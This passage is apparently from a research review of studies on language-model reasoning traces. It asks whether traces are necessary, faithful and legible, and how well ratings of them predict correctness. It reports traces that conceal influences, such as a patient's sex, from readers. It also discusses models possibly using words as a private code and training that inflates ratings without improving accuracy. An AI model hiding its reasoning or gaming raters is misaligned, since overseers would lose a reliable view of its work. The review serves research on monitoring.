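He and colleagues tested this on a puzzle equivalent to tracking an object through a series of rotations and naming its final orientation out of 60. Without the intermediate results, the ceiling on accuracy for long series is 1.67%, the same as guessing. Small transformers that had learned to write down each intermediate result solved series of every length up to 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced the traces with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

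Ordinary benchmarks can mix questions that require a trace with questions that don't, in proportions that depend on the model. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, replacing the trace with filler lowered the accuracy of four open-weight models by 52 to 60 percentage points. They still answered 13% to 33% of the problems correctly, and the largest model retained the most accuracy.

In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) estimate how much sequential work a model could do between one written token and the next. For Google's Gemma 3 models, they calculate upper limits of 4,490 successive simple operations for the smallest and 11,662 for the largest. The real figures may be much lower, but these limits don't rule out a good deal of unwritten reasoning. The limit depends on the model's design. In a recurrent network,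 which passes hidden information from each token to the next, it grows with the length of the text. It could also rise greatly if a model fed its internal states back into itself in place of words.

### What a necessary trace can leave out

Showing that a model needs its trace doesn't show that a reader will understand it. He and colleagues note that none of their theorems requires the trace to be faithful or readable. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* cites Levy and colleagues' argument that a trace may be better regarded as an "externalized computational state" than as a message. In principle, a model could use ordinary words as a private code, but Korbak and colleagues think that current models mostly use words as people do, because the models learned from human writing.

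If so, an error in a step that the model needs should usually make the answer wrong, so checking the steps should help predict correctness. The steps would also describe at least part of the computation. This is the best theoretical argument for rating traces, though it supports rating whether each step is correct more than rating clarity or style.

However, the rater has to be able to check the steps. A process reward model that scores a trace in a single pass has the same kind of limit as a model that answers in a single pass. According to He and colleagues, it can check a trace in which each step follows simply from the question and a few earlier steps. If the trace skips a long calculation, the rater would have to redo the calculation to verify the result, and it can't do that in one pass. A judge that writes out its own reasoning doesn't have this particular limit.

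Bürger and colleagues also found that a model can need its trace and still leave out something that influenced the answer. They distinguish four levels of necessity, using the example of a model whose diagnosis is influenced by the patient's age.

| Level | What the model needs the trace for | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Possibly nothing | The case is easy enough to diagnose without writing |
| 1 | Reaching the answer | The model must write out unit conversions, but can take age into account separately |
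| 2 | Processing the influence | Age slightly biases many of the written steps |
| 3 | Reasoning about the influence at length | The model must spend a number of consecutive tokens mainly on age |

In their main experiment, Qwen3-8B chose among ten thyroid conditions on the basis of 22 facts about a patient. Bürger and colleagues sampled at least a thousand traces with a given fact in the prompt and as many without it. They then calculated the smallest share of right answers that the fact must have influenced:

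share = (accuracy with the fact − accuracy without it) ÷ accuracy with the fact

If the model were right 50% of the time when told the patient's sex and 40% of the time otherwise, sex would have influenced at least 20% of the right answers.

The researchers considered a trace necessary only if the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the right diagnosis without one. Among answers that met this condition, the patient's sex influenced at least 19%, and a field labelled "query on thyroxine" influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason. When the researchers revealed these facts only after the trace had reached an answer, sex had 7% of its usual effect and the thyroxine field had 14%. Most of the influence must therefore have come through the written reasoning, even though a reader would have seen no sign of it.

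A trace like this could rightly earn a high rating for cogency, since it might give true and sufficient reasons for a correct diagnosis, but it would still be an incomplete account of why the model chose that diagnosis. The experiments covered harmless tasks and models of up to 31 billion parameters, and Bürger and colleagues couldn't explain how the influence worked. They expect traces to become reliable for influences that the model has to reason about at length (level 3). The argument from necessity is therefore stronger for an elaborate plan than for a slight bias.

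A rater also cannot tell by reading a trace whether it was necessary for the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that this requires changing the trace and observing what happens to the answer. If a highly rated trace proves necessary, that experiment provides most of the evidence for trusting it as an account of the model's reasoning.

### What a high rating adds

Correctness is easier to study, because a rating only has to be more common among right answers than wrong ones. Suppose that 70% of a model's answers are right, and that raters give high ratings to 80% of the traces with right answers and 50% of those with wrong ones. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a highly rated trace has the right answer:

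P(right | high) = (0.7 × 0.8) ÷ (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.56 ÷ 0.71 ≈ 0.79

A high rating raises the chance from 70% to about 79%. A low rating is more informative in this example, since it lowers the chance to about 48%.

Now suppose that developers reward the model for high ratings, and it learns to write traces that earn them 95% of the time whether the answer is right or wrong. Accuracy stays at 70%:

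P(right | high) = (0.7 × 0.95) ÷ (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.95) = 0.70

The rating's AUROC for correctness has fallen from 0.65 to 0.5, so it no longer predicts whether an answer is right. But the share of traces with high ratings has risen from 71% to 95%, which could easily look like progress. If training had also raised accuracy to 80%, then 80% of traces would have right answers whether or not they were rated highly. Researchers therefore need to test a rating again after using it in training.

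The important quantity is the ratio between the two rates, which is 1.6 before training (80% to 50%) and 1 afterwards. For some qualities, the ratio may be near 1 even without training on ratings. Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, compared 192,000 traces from 18 models with 1,346 records of people thinking aloud. People's reasoning became incoherent when they got a problem wrong, but the models' incorrect traces were still highly coherent. Incoherence may therefore be a less useful sign of error in models than in people.

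### Easy and hard questions

A rating can also correlate with correctness without helping anyone choose between two traces for the same question. Suppose a model answers one easy question and one hard question 100 times each. On the easy question, 90% of its answers are right and 80% of its traces get high ratings. On the hard question, 30% of its answers are right and 20% of its traces get high ratings. Suppose also that, within each question, right and wrong answers are equally likely to come with a highly rated trace. Across both questions, 78% of highly rated traces come with right answers, compared with 42% of the rest, but the rating doesn't help predict which answers to the same question are right.

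| | High rating, right | High rating, wrong | Low rating, right | Low rating, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question | 72 | 8 | 18 | 2 |
| Hard question | 6 | 14 | 24 | 56 |
| Both together | 78 | 22 | 42 | 58 |

On the easy question, 90% of answers are right whether the rating is high or low, and on the hard question 30% are, so the correlation within each question is zero. But when researchers pool all 200 traces, 78% of the highly rated ones have right answers, compared with 42% of the others, and the correlation is 0.37. This pooled correlation comes entirely from the difference in difficulty between the two questions.

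The pooled result is still useful, because someone who didn't know which questions were hard could use the ratings to decide which answers to double-check. But the ratings wouldn't help a developer who sampled many traces for one question and kept the best-rated, or one who rewarded the better-rated traces for each question. Pooling can also hide a real relationship. If a model writes more carefully when a question is hard, the better-rated traces for each question could be right more often even though the pooled correlation is zero.

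### Requirements for a fair test

A study of whether argument quality predicts correctness should therefore compare traces that answer the same question. Researchers can calculate an AUROC for each question and average the results. Each AUROC requires both correct and incorrect traces, so the findings apply only to questions that the model sometimes but not always gets right.

The raters shouldn't see the reference answer, though hiding it may not be enough when a rater can solve the problem itself. A useful control is to have the same rater score the question and final answer without the trace. If the rater's AUROC were 0.85 without the trace and 0.87 with it, the trace would have added little.

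Researchers also need to account for length, since some raters strongly favour longer arguments. A partial correlation estimates how closely ratings (*x*) and correctness (*y*) are related once the linear effect of length (*z*) has been removed:

*r*(*xy*·*z*) = (*r*(*xy*) − *r*(*xz*) *r*(*yz*)) ÷ √((1 − *r*(*xz*)²)(1 − *r*(*yz*)²))

Suppose that ratings correlate with correctness at 0.15 and with length at 0.5, and that length correlates with correctness at 0.3. The numerator of the partial correlation is then 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0, so length accounts for the whole relationship. The raters may still have been doing more than counting words. A trace may be long because the model checked its work, and controlling for length would then remove some of the quality the study set out to measure. It is best to report the correlation both with and without controlling for length.

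To study faithfulness, researchers need a measure that doesn't come from reading the trace. Otherwise they may only find that one judgement of plausibility predicts another. Interventions such as removing a fact from the prompt or altering a written step avoid this problem. The method that Bürger and colleagues used can show that a fact influenced at least 19% of a set of answers, but not which ones, so it can't show whether the better-rated traces were the faithful ones. Altering a step in a single trace and letting the model continue provides evidence about that trace, but only about the altered step. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that different tests rest on different assumptions and may capture different aspects of faithfulness. A rating that predicts the result of one test may fail to predict the result of another, so a convincing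 study would use at least two.

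## Correlation studies of trace quality and answer correctness

Researchers have tested whether two kinds of measure of a reasoning trace correlate with answer correctness. Measures of form describe what sentences do, such as stating a reason or expressing doubt. They would be very useful if they predicted correctness well, because they are easy to apply, and a program can do it without checking whether anything in the trace is true. Measures of content count mistakes, so they require a rater who can recognize errors such as 5 × 12 = 50.

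### How TRACE scores an argument

*TRACE* (Kim and Yang, 2026) is the most direct test of a measure taken from argumentation theory. It starts from Toulmin's model of argument, in which *data* support a *claim*, a *warrant* connects the data to the claim, and *backing* supports the warrant. A *qualifier* expresses how certain something is, and a *rebuttal* raises an exception or counterargument. The paper adds two elements from the psychologist John Flavell's work on how people oversee their own thinking. These are *monitoring*, which includes remarks such as "Wait, I need to be more careful", and *evaluation*, which includes judgements about whether some reasoning is right.

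A small classifier gives each sentence of a trace any number of these eight labels. It was trained on about 100,000 sentences labelled by larger models. Three researchers labelled 400 sentences by hand, with agreement of 0.67 (Cohen's kappa), and the classifier's average F1 score against their labels was also 0.67. (F1 combines the share of the classifier's labels that are right with the share of the true labels it finds.) Its score was highest for qualifiers, at 0.82, because words like "probably" mark them, and lowest for warrants, the element that most resembles sufficiency, at 0.55.

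The TRACE score has two parts. *State validity* (V) is the average, over all sentences, of how well a sentence's labels match the nearest combination on a list of allowed ones:

match = labels in both ÷ labels in either

The list contains five single elements (claim, data, warrant, backing and evaluation) and five pairs, such as data with a warrant. A claim alone therefore scores 1, a claim with a qualifier scores 0.5, and monitoring alone scores 0.

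*Transition coherence* (C) depends on which labels follow which. Transitions from data to a claim or from monitoring to data are good. Transitions from monitoring to a qualifier or from one qualifier to another are bad, and most others are neutral.

C = ½ × ((good transitions − bad transitions) ÷ all transitions + 1)

TRACE = 0.7 × V + 0.3 × C

Suppose the classifier labels the first two sentences of the sound bakery trace as data and the last as a claim. Every sentence matches an allowed state, so V is 1. One transition is neutral and the other is good, so C is 0.75 and the total is 0.925. The false-premise trace that ends in 22 has the same structure, so it also scores 0.925.

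Now suppose the model writes "Wait, do the 38 include the neighbour's 4?" after the first sentence and then continues correctly to 18. The labels become data, monitoring, data, claim. V falls to 0.75 and C rises to 0.83. Adding the question lowers the total to 0.775, even though it is the one question that could have prevented the mistake.

Kim and Yang acknowledge that the score measures structure, not factual correctness. In one real case they describe, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.86 for a well-organised answer to a chemistry question, though the answer relied on a false premise about how fast oxygen reacts in acid. In another, a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, scored 0.42 for a hesitant but correct psychiatric diagnosis.

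### The correlation of 0.74

Kim and Yang collected 26,320 traces from seven models on 39 benchmarks, with up to 100 questions from each benchmark. Across the 273 combinations of model and benchmark, the correlation between average TRACE score and accuracy was 0.74. Simpler properties of the text correlated much more weakly with accuracy: −0.15 for length, −0.21 for variety of vocabulary, and 0.22 for perplexity, which measures how unexpected another language model finds the text.

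Each of the 273 points is an average, so the correlation could come largely from differences between easy and hard benchmarks. The results for single models suggest this. Across the 39 benchmarks, the correlation between a model's average score and its accuracy ranged from 0.78 to 0.91, depending on the model. Kim and Yang correctly take this as evidence that the relationship holds within a single model, but a model that hesitates more on benchmarks it finds hard would produce the same pattern.

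Comparing the seven models on the same benchmarks removes much of the difference in difficulty. Kim and Yang's published averages are enough to calculate this correlation for each group of benchmarks.

| Benchmarks | Range of accuracy | *r* across the seven models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 37–77% | 0.92 |
| MMLU (college subjects) | 73–94% | 0.71 |
| MMLU-Pro | 70–84% | 0.53 |
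| AIME (competition mathematics) | 32–92% | 0.32 |
| SuperGPQA | 38–62% | 0.29 |
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 95–99% | −0.05 |
| ARC (school science) | 81–98% | −0.16 |

The average of these seven correlations is 0.36, about half the headline figure. With only seven models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant, and only GPQA's does. The results for GSM8K and ARC mean little because most of the models got nearly everything right. The AIME result is more troubling because accuracy varied widely. DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both averaged about 0.58 on TRACE, but DeepSeek-R1 answered 92% of the problems correctly and Claude only 32%.

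Kim and Yang also found that individual traces with right answers scored higher than those with wrong answers in all six subject areas, by between 0.038 (business, economics and law) and 0.071 (natural sciences). If we assume that the scores in each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, these gaps would correspond to AUROCs of about 0.61 and 0.69. Differences in style between models can change scores by much more than this. On GSM8K, where every model was at least 95% accurate, average scores ranged from 0.59 for DeepSeek-R1 to 0.75 for gpt-oss-120b.

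Differences in difficulty probably also contribute to the gaps. The mathematics and logic group, for example, includes GSM8K, where traces averaged 0.66, and AIME, where they averaged 0.60. Because GSM8K also supplied a larger share of right answers, this difference would create some of the group's 0.057 gap even if the scores could not distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either benchmark.

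Kim and Yang tried many ways of dividing transitions into good and bad, and kept the one whose scores correlated best with benchmark accuracy. They picked the 0.7 weighting partly for the same reason. The simpler measures that TRACE beat had no such tuning. Tuning a measure this way inflates the correlation unless researchers then test it on new data. The inflation may be modest, because transitions account for only 30% of the score and the theory limited which divisions made sense. The published confidence interval of 0.68 to 0.79 does not account for the search over designs, and it treats the 273 averages as independent even though they come from only seven models.

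One of Kim and Yang's experiments compared traces for the same prompts. DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B responded to each prompt, and GPT-4.1 picked the better response. The model with the higher TRACE score won 64% of the time in mathematics, 56% in coding and 50%, the level of chance, in creative writing. Using the same prompts controls for difficulty, but the experiment measures agreement with a judge's preference, not correctness. Kim and Yang also used TRACE as a training reward, which tests something different from a correlation.

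### Coherence and hesitation

By contrast, scores from the contradiction check that Şenol and colleagues used to measure coherence had a correlation of −0.08 with accuracy (confidence interval −0.44 to 0.29). Phi-2 had the highest coherence score of the seven models but the lowest accuracy, at 43%. On a set of yes-or-no general-knowledge questions, 97% of Phi-2's sentence pairs were free of contradiction, but only 52% of its answers were right.

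Both studies correlated averages and measured form, yet their correlations were 0.74 and −0.08. The choice of models and benchmarks may explain some of the difference, as may TRACE's tuning. TRACE's penalty for hesitation is another likely reason. A model often writes "maybe" or "let me check" because the question is hard for it, so a lack of hesitation can suggest that it knows the answer. Şenol and colleagues' measure ignores hesitation, and a model can avoid contradicting itself whether or not it knows the answer. If this explanation is right, TRACE partly measures expressed confidence, and it would stop predicting correctness for a model that always sounds sure.

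Li and colleagues' study comparing models with people thinking aloud gives more detail about coherence. They used GPT-4.1 to score each trace on 28 features of reasoning as 0 (absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (present), with an adjustment for length. The table gives averages for 30 problems that both people and models attempted.

| Feature | People, right | People, wrong | Models, right | Models, wrong |
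|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical coherence | 1.81 | 1.02 | 1.94 | 1.76 |
| Verifying individual steps | 0.55 | 0.32 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Evaluating overall progress | 0.69 | 0.56 | 1.06 | 0.46 |

Coherence was 0.79 lower when people got a problem wrong, but only 0.18 lower when models did. Li and colleagues suggest that language models may produce locally consistent text by default, regardless of the reasoning behind it.

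The models checked their work far less in wrong traces than in right ones, and the difference was larger than it was for people. People who were failing instead talked more about their own limits, with remarks such as "I am not good at this type of problems." Missing checks may therefore be a better sign of failure in a model's trace than confusion is.

This result is uncertain, partly because GPT-4.1 both scored the features and judged whether answers were right, so its mistakes in the two tasks could be related. The type of problem could also have affected the result. Models verified their work less on open-ended problems, such as analysing a case, than on problems with definite answers. If they also failed more often on the open-ended problems, verification would correlate with success even if it didn't help.

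In Li and colleagues' larger collection of traces, the 28 features were on average 2.4 times as strongly associated with success on open-ended problems as on well-defined ones. Good structure may matter most when there is no standard procedure to follow. When a problem had no definite answer, GPT-4.1 judged the response by comparing it with one from Claude Sonnet 4.5. If GPT-4.1 gave higher scores for good structure itself, that would also strengthen the association.

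The same ambiguity affects an experiment in which Li and colleagues told models to structure their reasoning like successful traces. Accuracy on open-ended problems rose by 9.7 percentage points for the strongest models, while weaker models lost accuracy. This is better evidence than a correlation would be that structure affects the result, at least as scored by a judge. It also suggests that a structure that helps one model can hinder another.

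### What follows exploration

*Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2025) examines the order of a model's activities as it works on harder mathematics. It borrows a scheme that the mathematician Alan Schoenfeld devised by watching people solve problems, and labels each sentence as one of eight kinds of episode: reading, analysing, planning, implementing, exploring, verifying, monitoring or answering. GPT-5 labelled the sentences and agreed with human labels on 86% of those in a test set.

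They then fitted a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a right answer from a weighted sum of features, to 500 traces from five reasoning models. The features were the length of the trace and of the thinking within it, the share of the text in each kind of episode, and how often one kind followed another. A penalty pushed the weights of unhelpful features towards zero.

The share of the trace that the model spent exploring, or trying out tentative ideas, had the largest negative weight (−0.54). Moving from exploration to monitoring (+0.41) or fresh analysis (+0.31) had a positive weight, while moving straight to verification (−0.45) or an answer (−0.41) had a negative one. Unsuccessful models seem to have tested or adopted tentative ideas too soon, without pausing to reconsider them as successful models did.

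This conflicts with TRACE. Kim and Yang class a move from a qualifier to monitoring as a bad transition, a sign of hesitation without progress, but the closest equivalent in the episode study, from exploring to monitoring, had the largest positive weight. Qualifiers and exploration are different categories, though both consist largely of tentative language such as "maybe". Both results could be correct for their own data, since TRACE's transitions were fitted across many benchmarks and the episode study used only olympiad-level problems. Doubt may mean that the model is lost on an easy question, but may prevent a mistake on a hard one. A fixed list of good and bad transitions is unlikely to suit every task.

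The weights have limits of their own. They indicate the direction of each association, but not how accurately the features together predict a right answer. The regression also had no feature for the difficulty of the problem, and a hard problem could cause both more exploration and more wrong answers. Difficulty can change a trace's structure a great deal. Qwen-3-32B in its reasoning mode spent 11% of its text on verification for the olympiad-level problems, but 56% for a sample of school-level ones from GSM8K. (DeepSeek-R1 went slightly the other way, from 10% to 8%.)

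### Counting mistakes in a trace

Measures of content have a clearer relationship with correctness. *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses a panel of language models to look for defects in traces. Each juror reads the problem, the numbered steps and the final solution, then lists any defects, giving the step, an explanation, a quotation and a severity from neutral to fatal for each. The jurors then argue about their lists until they stop raising new points. A moderator decides who speaks and writes up the consensus. It sees only the discussion, so that it can't favour its own opinion of the trace.

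Wang and colleagues tested the method on 200 solutions to competition problems in which people had marked the incorrect steps. They report balanced F1, which is high only if a rater finds most of the incorrect steps and accepts most of the correct ones. The best of three copies of the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b scored about 69 out of 100 alone, while the three together scored 82. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 74 alone and GPT-5.4 scored 84. On a second benchmark, with longer traces from several subjects, the three copies together scored only 62.

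Wang and colleagues then had a model called nemotron-3-super attempt each of the 30 problems of the 2026 AIME competition 64 times. It got 80% of the 1,920 attempts right. The jury, whose four members did not include nemotron-3-super, found an average of 0.99 defects in traces with right answers and 4.86 in traces with wrong ones. Fatal defects averaged 0.17 and 2.31, respectively.

Wang and colleagues also report how many traces had at least one defect more serious than neutral.

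| | Wrong answer | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one defect | 372 | 505 |
| No defect | 12 | 1,031 |

The jury found a defect in 97% of the traces with wrong answers. A clean trace was therefore strong evidence of a right answer, since 99% of clean traces had one, compared with 80% of all traces. A defect was much weaker evidence of a wrong answer, because 58% of the traces with defects still had the right answer. The jury's yes-or-no verdict has an AUROC of 0.82 for correctness, well above the 0.61 to 0.69 estimated for TRACE, although the tasks differ and the TRACE estimates depend on an assumed spread.

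These figures pool all 30 problems, so they partly reflect differences in difficulty. The traces also averaged about 154 steps, and a longer trace gives the jury more to object to. Wang and colleagues' data include 64 attempts at each problem, which would allow a fairer comparison of right and wrong traces for the same problem.

### Predicting correctness without the trace

The jurors could also solve the problems themselves, so a question-only baseline is especially important here. Suppose a rater solves each problem without reading the trace and objects whenever its answer differs from the model's. If the rater is right 90% of the time and never makes the same mistake as the model, it will object to every wrong answer and to 10% of the right ones. Its AUROC for correctness would be 0.95, higher than the jury's 0.82.

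The jury's 505 objections to traces with right answers are therefore useful evidence that the jurors were responding to something in the steps. The objections make the jury worse at predicting correctness, but a rater that only compared answers would have had no reason to object to most of these traces. The defects are still the jury's opinion, and expert checks are needed to settle whether the steps were really faulty and how often a right answer rests on bad reasoning.

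A further experiment tested whether the jury's explanations were useful. Nemotron-3-super retried the problems behind the 877 traces with defects, where its first attempts had been 57.6% correct. It got 71.2% right when told only which steps the jury had objected to, and 76.2% when also given the explanations and severities. The five-point difference suggests that the explanations contained information about the mistakes, though a juror who explains an error in detail may also give away part of the solution. The experiment didn't include a retry without feedback, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from trying again.

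### Mistakes that don't affect the answer

Some defects in traces with right answers may be real mistakes that the model later corrected or ignored. *ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,260 mathematics, science and argumentation traces into graphs that connect each step to the earlier steps it draws on. A judge then marked whether each reasoning step in the mathematics and science traces was logically correct. For reasoning models, most of the wrong steps did not lead to the final answer.

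One reason is that these models often check a step soon after writing it. Lee and colleagues counted an average of 19.1 such checks per trace, compared with 6.1 checks of a complete answer. When a model explicitly corrected an earlier step, the correction was more likely than the original to be right and to contribute to a correct final answer.

A rating that subtracts a point for every mistake would penalise a model for mistakes it had already fixed. A better rating would count only the mistakes that the final answer depends on. This requires mapping the structure of the argument to find the steps the answer relies on, then having a rater check whether those steps are right.

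People can draw such maps consistently. Pairs of annotators labelled 31 traces independently, and their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.89 for the function of each step and 0.92 for the connections. The annotators had helped design the scheme, which may have made agreement easier. Still, the best pair of experts judging the cogency of debate arguments reached only 0.44, so agreeing on what a step does appears to be much easier than agreeing on how good an argument is.

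### Legibility to a weaker model

A trace's quality can also be judged by whether a less capable reader can follow it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito, 2026) tests this by giving a weak model progressively longer beginnings of a strong model's trace and asking it to finish the problem each time. A trace's *transfer utility* is the weak model's average accuracy over all these portions, so it is high if even the early steps help.

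Roytburg and colleagues collected 84,396 traces from 12 open-weight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science and law-school logic puzzles. The most accurate model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 81% of the problems right but ranked 11th for transfer utility, which is how useful a model's traces are to weaker models. OpenReasoning-32B got 58% right and ranked 2nd. The researchers report a rank correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, and conclude that training models for accuracy has made their traces less useful to weaker ones.

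The evidence for this trade-off between accuracy and legibility is weak. Kimi-K2-Thinking was the third most accurate model and ranked first for transfer utility, while Magistral-Small ranked last with middling accuracy. The correlation based only on the 12 models' overall ranks is about −0.17, which is too small to distinguish from zero with so few models. Still, the ranking shows that an accurate model's traces aren't necessarily easy to use.

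Roytburg and colleagues measured transfer utility only on problems that every strong model had solved. That set included no wrong answers to predict, so their study can't show whether a more legible trace is more likely to reach the right answer.

Roytburg and colleagues tested whether existing reward models detect legibility. Two reward models that score whole responses gave slightly lower scores to models with high transfer utility, with correlations of −0.26 and −0.30. These correlations shrank to −0.08 and −0.09 when the comparison included only problems that all 12 models had answered correctly, so most of the apparent relationship came from differences in accuracy. A process reward model's scores were unrelated to transfer utility in both comparisons.

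Legibility may matter more for detecting mistakes than for avoiding them. Roytburg and colleagues asked weak models to judge whether complete traces were correct, including some in which a larger model had planted an error. In mathematics, the weak judges raised fewer false alarms when a strong model's traces had high transfer utility. The rank correlation between transfer utility and the share of objections that were justified was 0.90 for one judge, and 0.84 after accounting for length. In graduate-level science, a correlation of 0.77 fell to −0.09 after accounting for length. A weak judge can redo a clearly written calculation, but it can't check a scientific claim without knowing the relevant facts, however clearly the claim is written.

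## Expert checks of right answers with faulty reasoning

On hard questions, only an expert can tell whether a model jury's objection to a trace is justified. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) had physicists look for mistakes in solutions to difficult problems, then tested whether language models could find the same mistakes.

### Labelling 237 physics solutions

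The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be hard for models. Yeadon and colleagues selected physics questions that required several steps of reasoning and had one exact answer. After they dropped the ill-posed ones, 79 remained. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each answered every question once in numbered steps, which produced 237 traces. Any errors in the traces were the models' own.

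One label records whether each trace's final answer is right, and another identifies the first step that states something false. A false statement counts as an error even if the model later corrects it or never uses it. Leaving out a derivation does not count, so the bakery trace that says "The bakery parted with most of them. That leaves 18" would pass, even though its premises are not enough to derive 18. Abandoning an approach isn't an error either, unless the model makes a false claim while trying it.

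Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 traces. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 labelled all 237 by proposing labels and criticising each other's proposals. The lead author then settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 130 | 24 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 83 |

About 16% of the right answers (24 of 154) had an error in their reasoning trace. Every trace without an error had the right answer, as expected, since a wrong answer is itself a false statement. The labellers could also see the reference answers, so they knew that any trace with a wrong answer contained an error.

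### Agreement on answers, errors and steps

Before the main study, six annotators independently labelled the same 18 traces. Pairs of annotators agreed 93.0% of the time on whether the answer was right and 85.9% on whether the trace contained an error, but only 43.4% on which step was the first false one. Counting neighbouring steps as a match raised the last figure to 64.3%. These figures aren't corrected for chance, so they aren't comparable with the alphas for debate arguments. In the main study, the physicists and the models chose the same step 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance.

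The annotators also rated each trace's coherence, but 92.2% of their 103 ratings had the same value. A rating this uniform can't predict much, because 35% of the traces in the full set had wrong answers, and a rating that singled out only 8% of traces would miss most of the wrong answers. Yeadon and colleagues dropped the coherence rating. They also dropped a classification of error types, in which two categories made up three-quarters of the labels.

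### Model judges without the answer

Eight language models then judged the traces by the same rules. Yeadon and colleagues measured their performance by balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of faulty traces flagged + share of clean traces passed)

Guessing gives 0.5, as does flagging everything. The table shows how the judges did when they saw only the problem and the trace.

| Judge | Faulty traces flagged | Clean traces passed | Balanced accuracy |
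|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 8% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 68% | 38% | 0.528 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 34% | 74% | 0.540 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 65% | 54% | 0.595 |
| Grok 4.3 | 43% | 84% | 0.632 |
| Kimi K3 | 39% | 90% | 0.644 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77% | 82% | 0.795 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 73% | 96% | 0.844 |

The judges averaged 0.637, but they differed so much that the average describes none of them well. DeepSeek-V4-Flash flagged nearly every trace, so it caught nearly all the faulty ones. On average, the judges flagged 62% of the faulty traces but identified the step containing the error in only 26%.

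### What the reference answer adds

Yeadon and colleagues next gave the judges the correct answer, with a warning that a right answer doesn't prove the reasoning is sound. Average balanced accuracy rose to 0.796. The share of traces that judges flagged rose by 29.9 percentage points among those with wrong answers, but fell by 8.3 points, equivalent to two traces, among the 24 with right answers and faulty reasoning. The 95% confidence interval for the latter change runs from a fall of 19.6 points to a rise of 3.0, so the decline isn't statistically significant, but there is no evidence of a gain. Among all traces with right answers, balanced accuracy barely changed, from 0.586 to 0.597.

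Overall balanced accuracy can be high even when a method detects no faulty reasoning behind right answers. Suppose a program ignores the reasoning and flags a trace whenever its answer differs from the reference. It would catch the 83 faulty traces with wrong answers, miss the 24 with right answers and never flag a clean trace. Its balanced accuracy would be ½ × (83/107 + 1), or 0.888, which is higher than any judge achieved without the answer.

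The judges behaved somewhat like this program when they saw the answer only after giving a verdict. Of the traces they had passed, they changed their minds about 93.8% of those with wrong answers, but only 18.0% of those with right answers but faulty reasoning. Learning that the answer was right also led them to withdraw some correct objections.

### Changing the answer but not the reasoning

These comparisons involve different traces, and errors behind right answers may be harder to spot. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran an experiment in which they changed only the answer they told the judge was correct. They left out Kimi K3 because they couldn't fix its randomness setting.

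Seven judges checked 82 traces with wrong answers, using each trace's own wrong answer as the reference. The share of traces they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 38.9 points lower than when they were given no answer. In 177 cases, a judge had named the exact faulty step without seeing any answer. In these cases, judges passed the trace 1.1% of the time when shown the true answer, but 55.4% of the time when shown the trace's wrong answer.

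The researchers also tried the reverse on 50 clean traces, telling the judge that another model's wrong answer to the same question was correct. The share of traces flagged rose by 58.0 percentage points. In 82.9% of the new objections, the judge placed the supposed error in a reasoning step before the conclusion. In the bakery example, this would be like giving a judge the sound trace, which ends in 18, with an answer key of 22, and the judge deciding that adding 38 and 4 was a mistake.

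Even the strongest judges flagged far fewer of the faulty traces when given the matching wrong answer as the reference. Fable 5 dropped from 83% to 19%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 84% to 27%. Yeadon and colleagues point out that relying on the reference isn't necessarily irrational, because a trustworthy answer key is evidence about whether a trace contains a mistake. But this reliance means that a quality rating made with the answer in view partly measures correctness.

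Judges of other kinds of work make similar mistakes. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a bias, meaning that a judge ignores bad steps when the result is right. Its example is the argument that 3.8 is greater than 3.11 because 3.8 has fewer digits.

A wrong answer key may distort the ranking of answers less than it distorts their marks. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark 1,151 answers to school and textbook physics questions. The average error in the models' combined marks was 12.7% of the available marks without a solution, 8.3% with the correct solution and 31.6% with a deliberately false one. But the rank correlation with human marks fell only from 0.849 without a solution to 0.772 with the false one. Most questions were worth one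 or two marks, so the result may not extend to long derivations.

### When the answer key is wrong

False reference answers also occur naturally. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues closely reviewed 99 of the exam's physics questions and judged 16 of the answers wrong or unphysical. They used corrected answers in their experiments.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked physicists to review 98 of the exam's physics questions for which an automatic grader had rejected every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol. The physicists attributed 86 of the failures to a faulty question or reference answer, four to the grader and eight to the model. These proportions apply only to questions on which every attempt was rejected, so they don't imply that most of the exam is faulty.

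If researchers had used the original answer key to test whether reasoning quality predicts correctness, many sound traces would have counted as evidence against it because the key marked their answers wrong. A judge that saw the key might have reported errors that weren't in those traces, which would have made reasoning quality look like a better predictor than it was.

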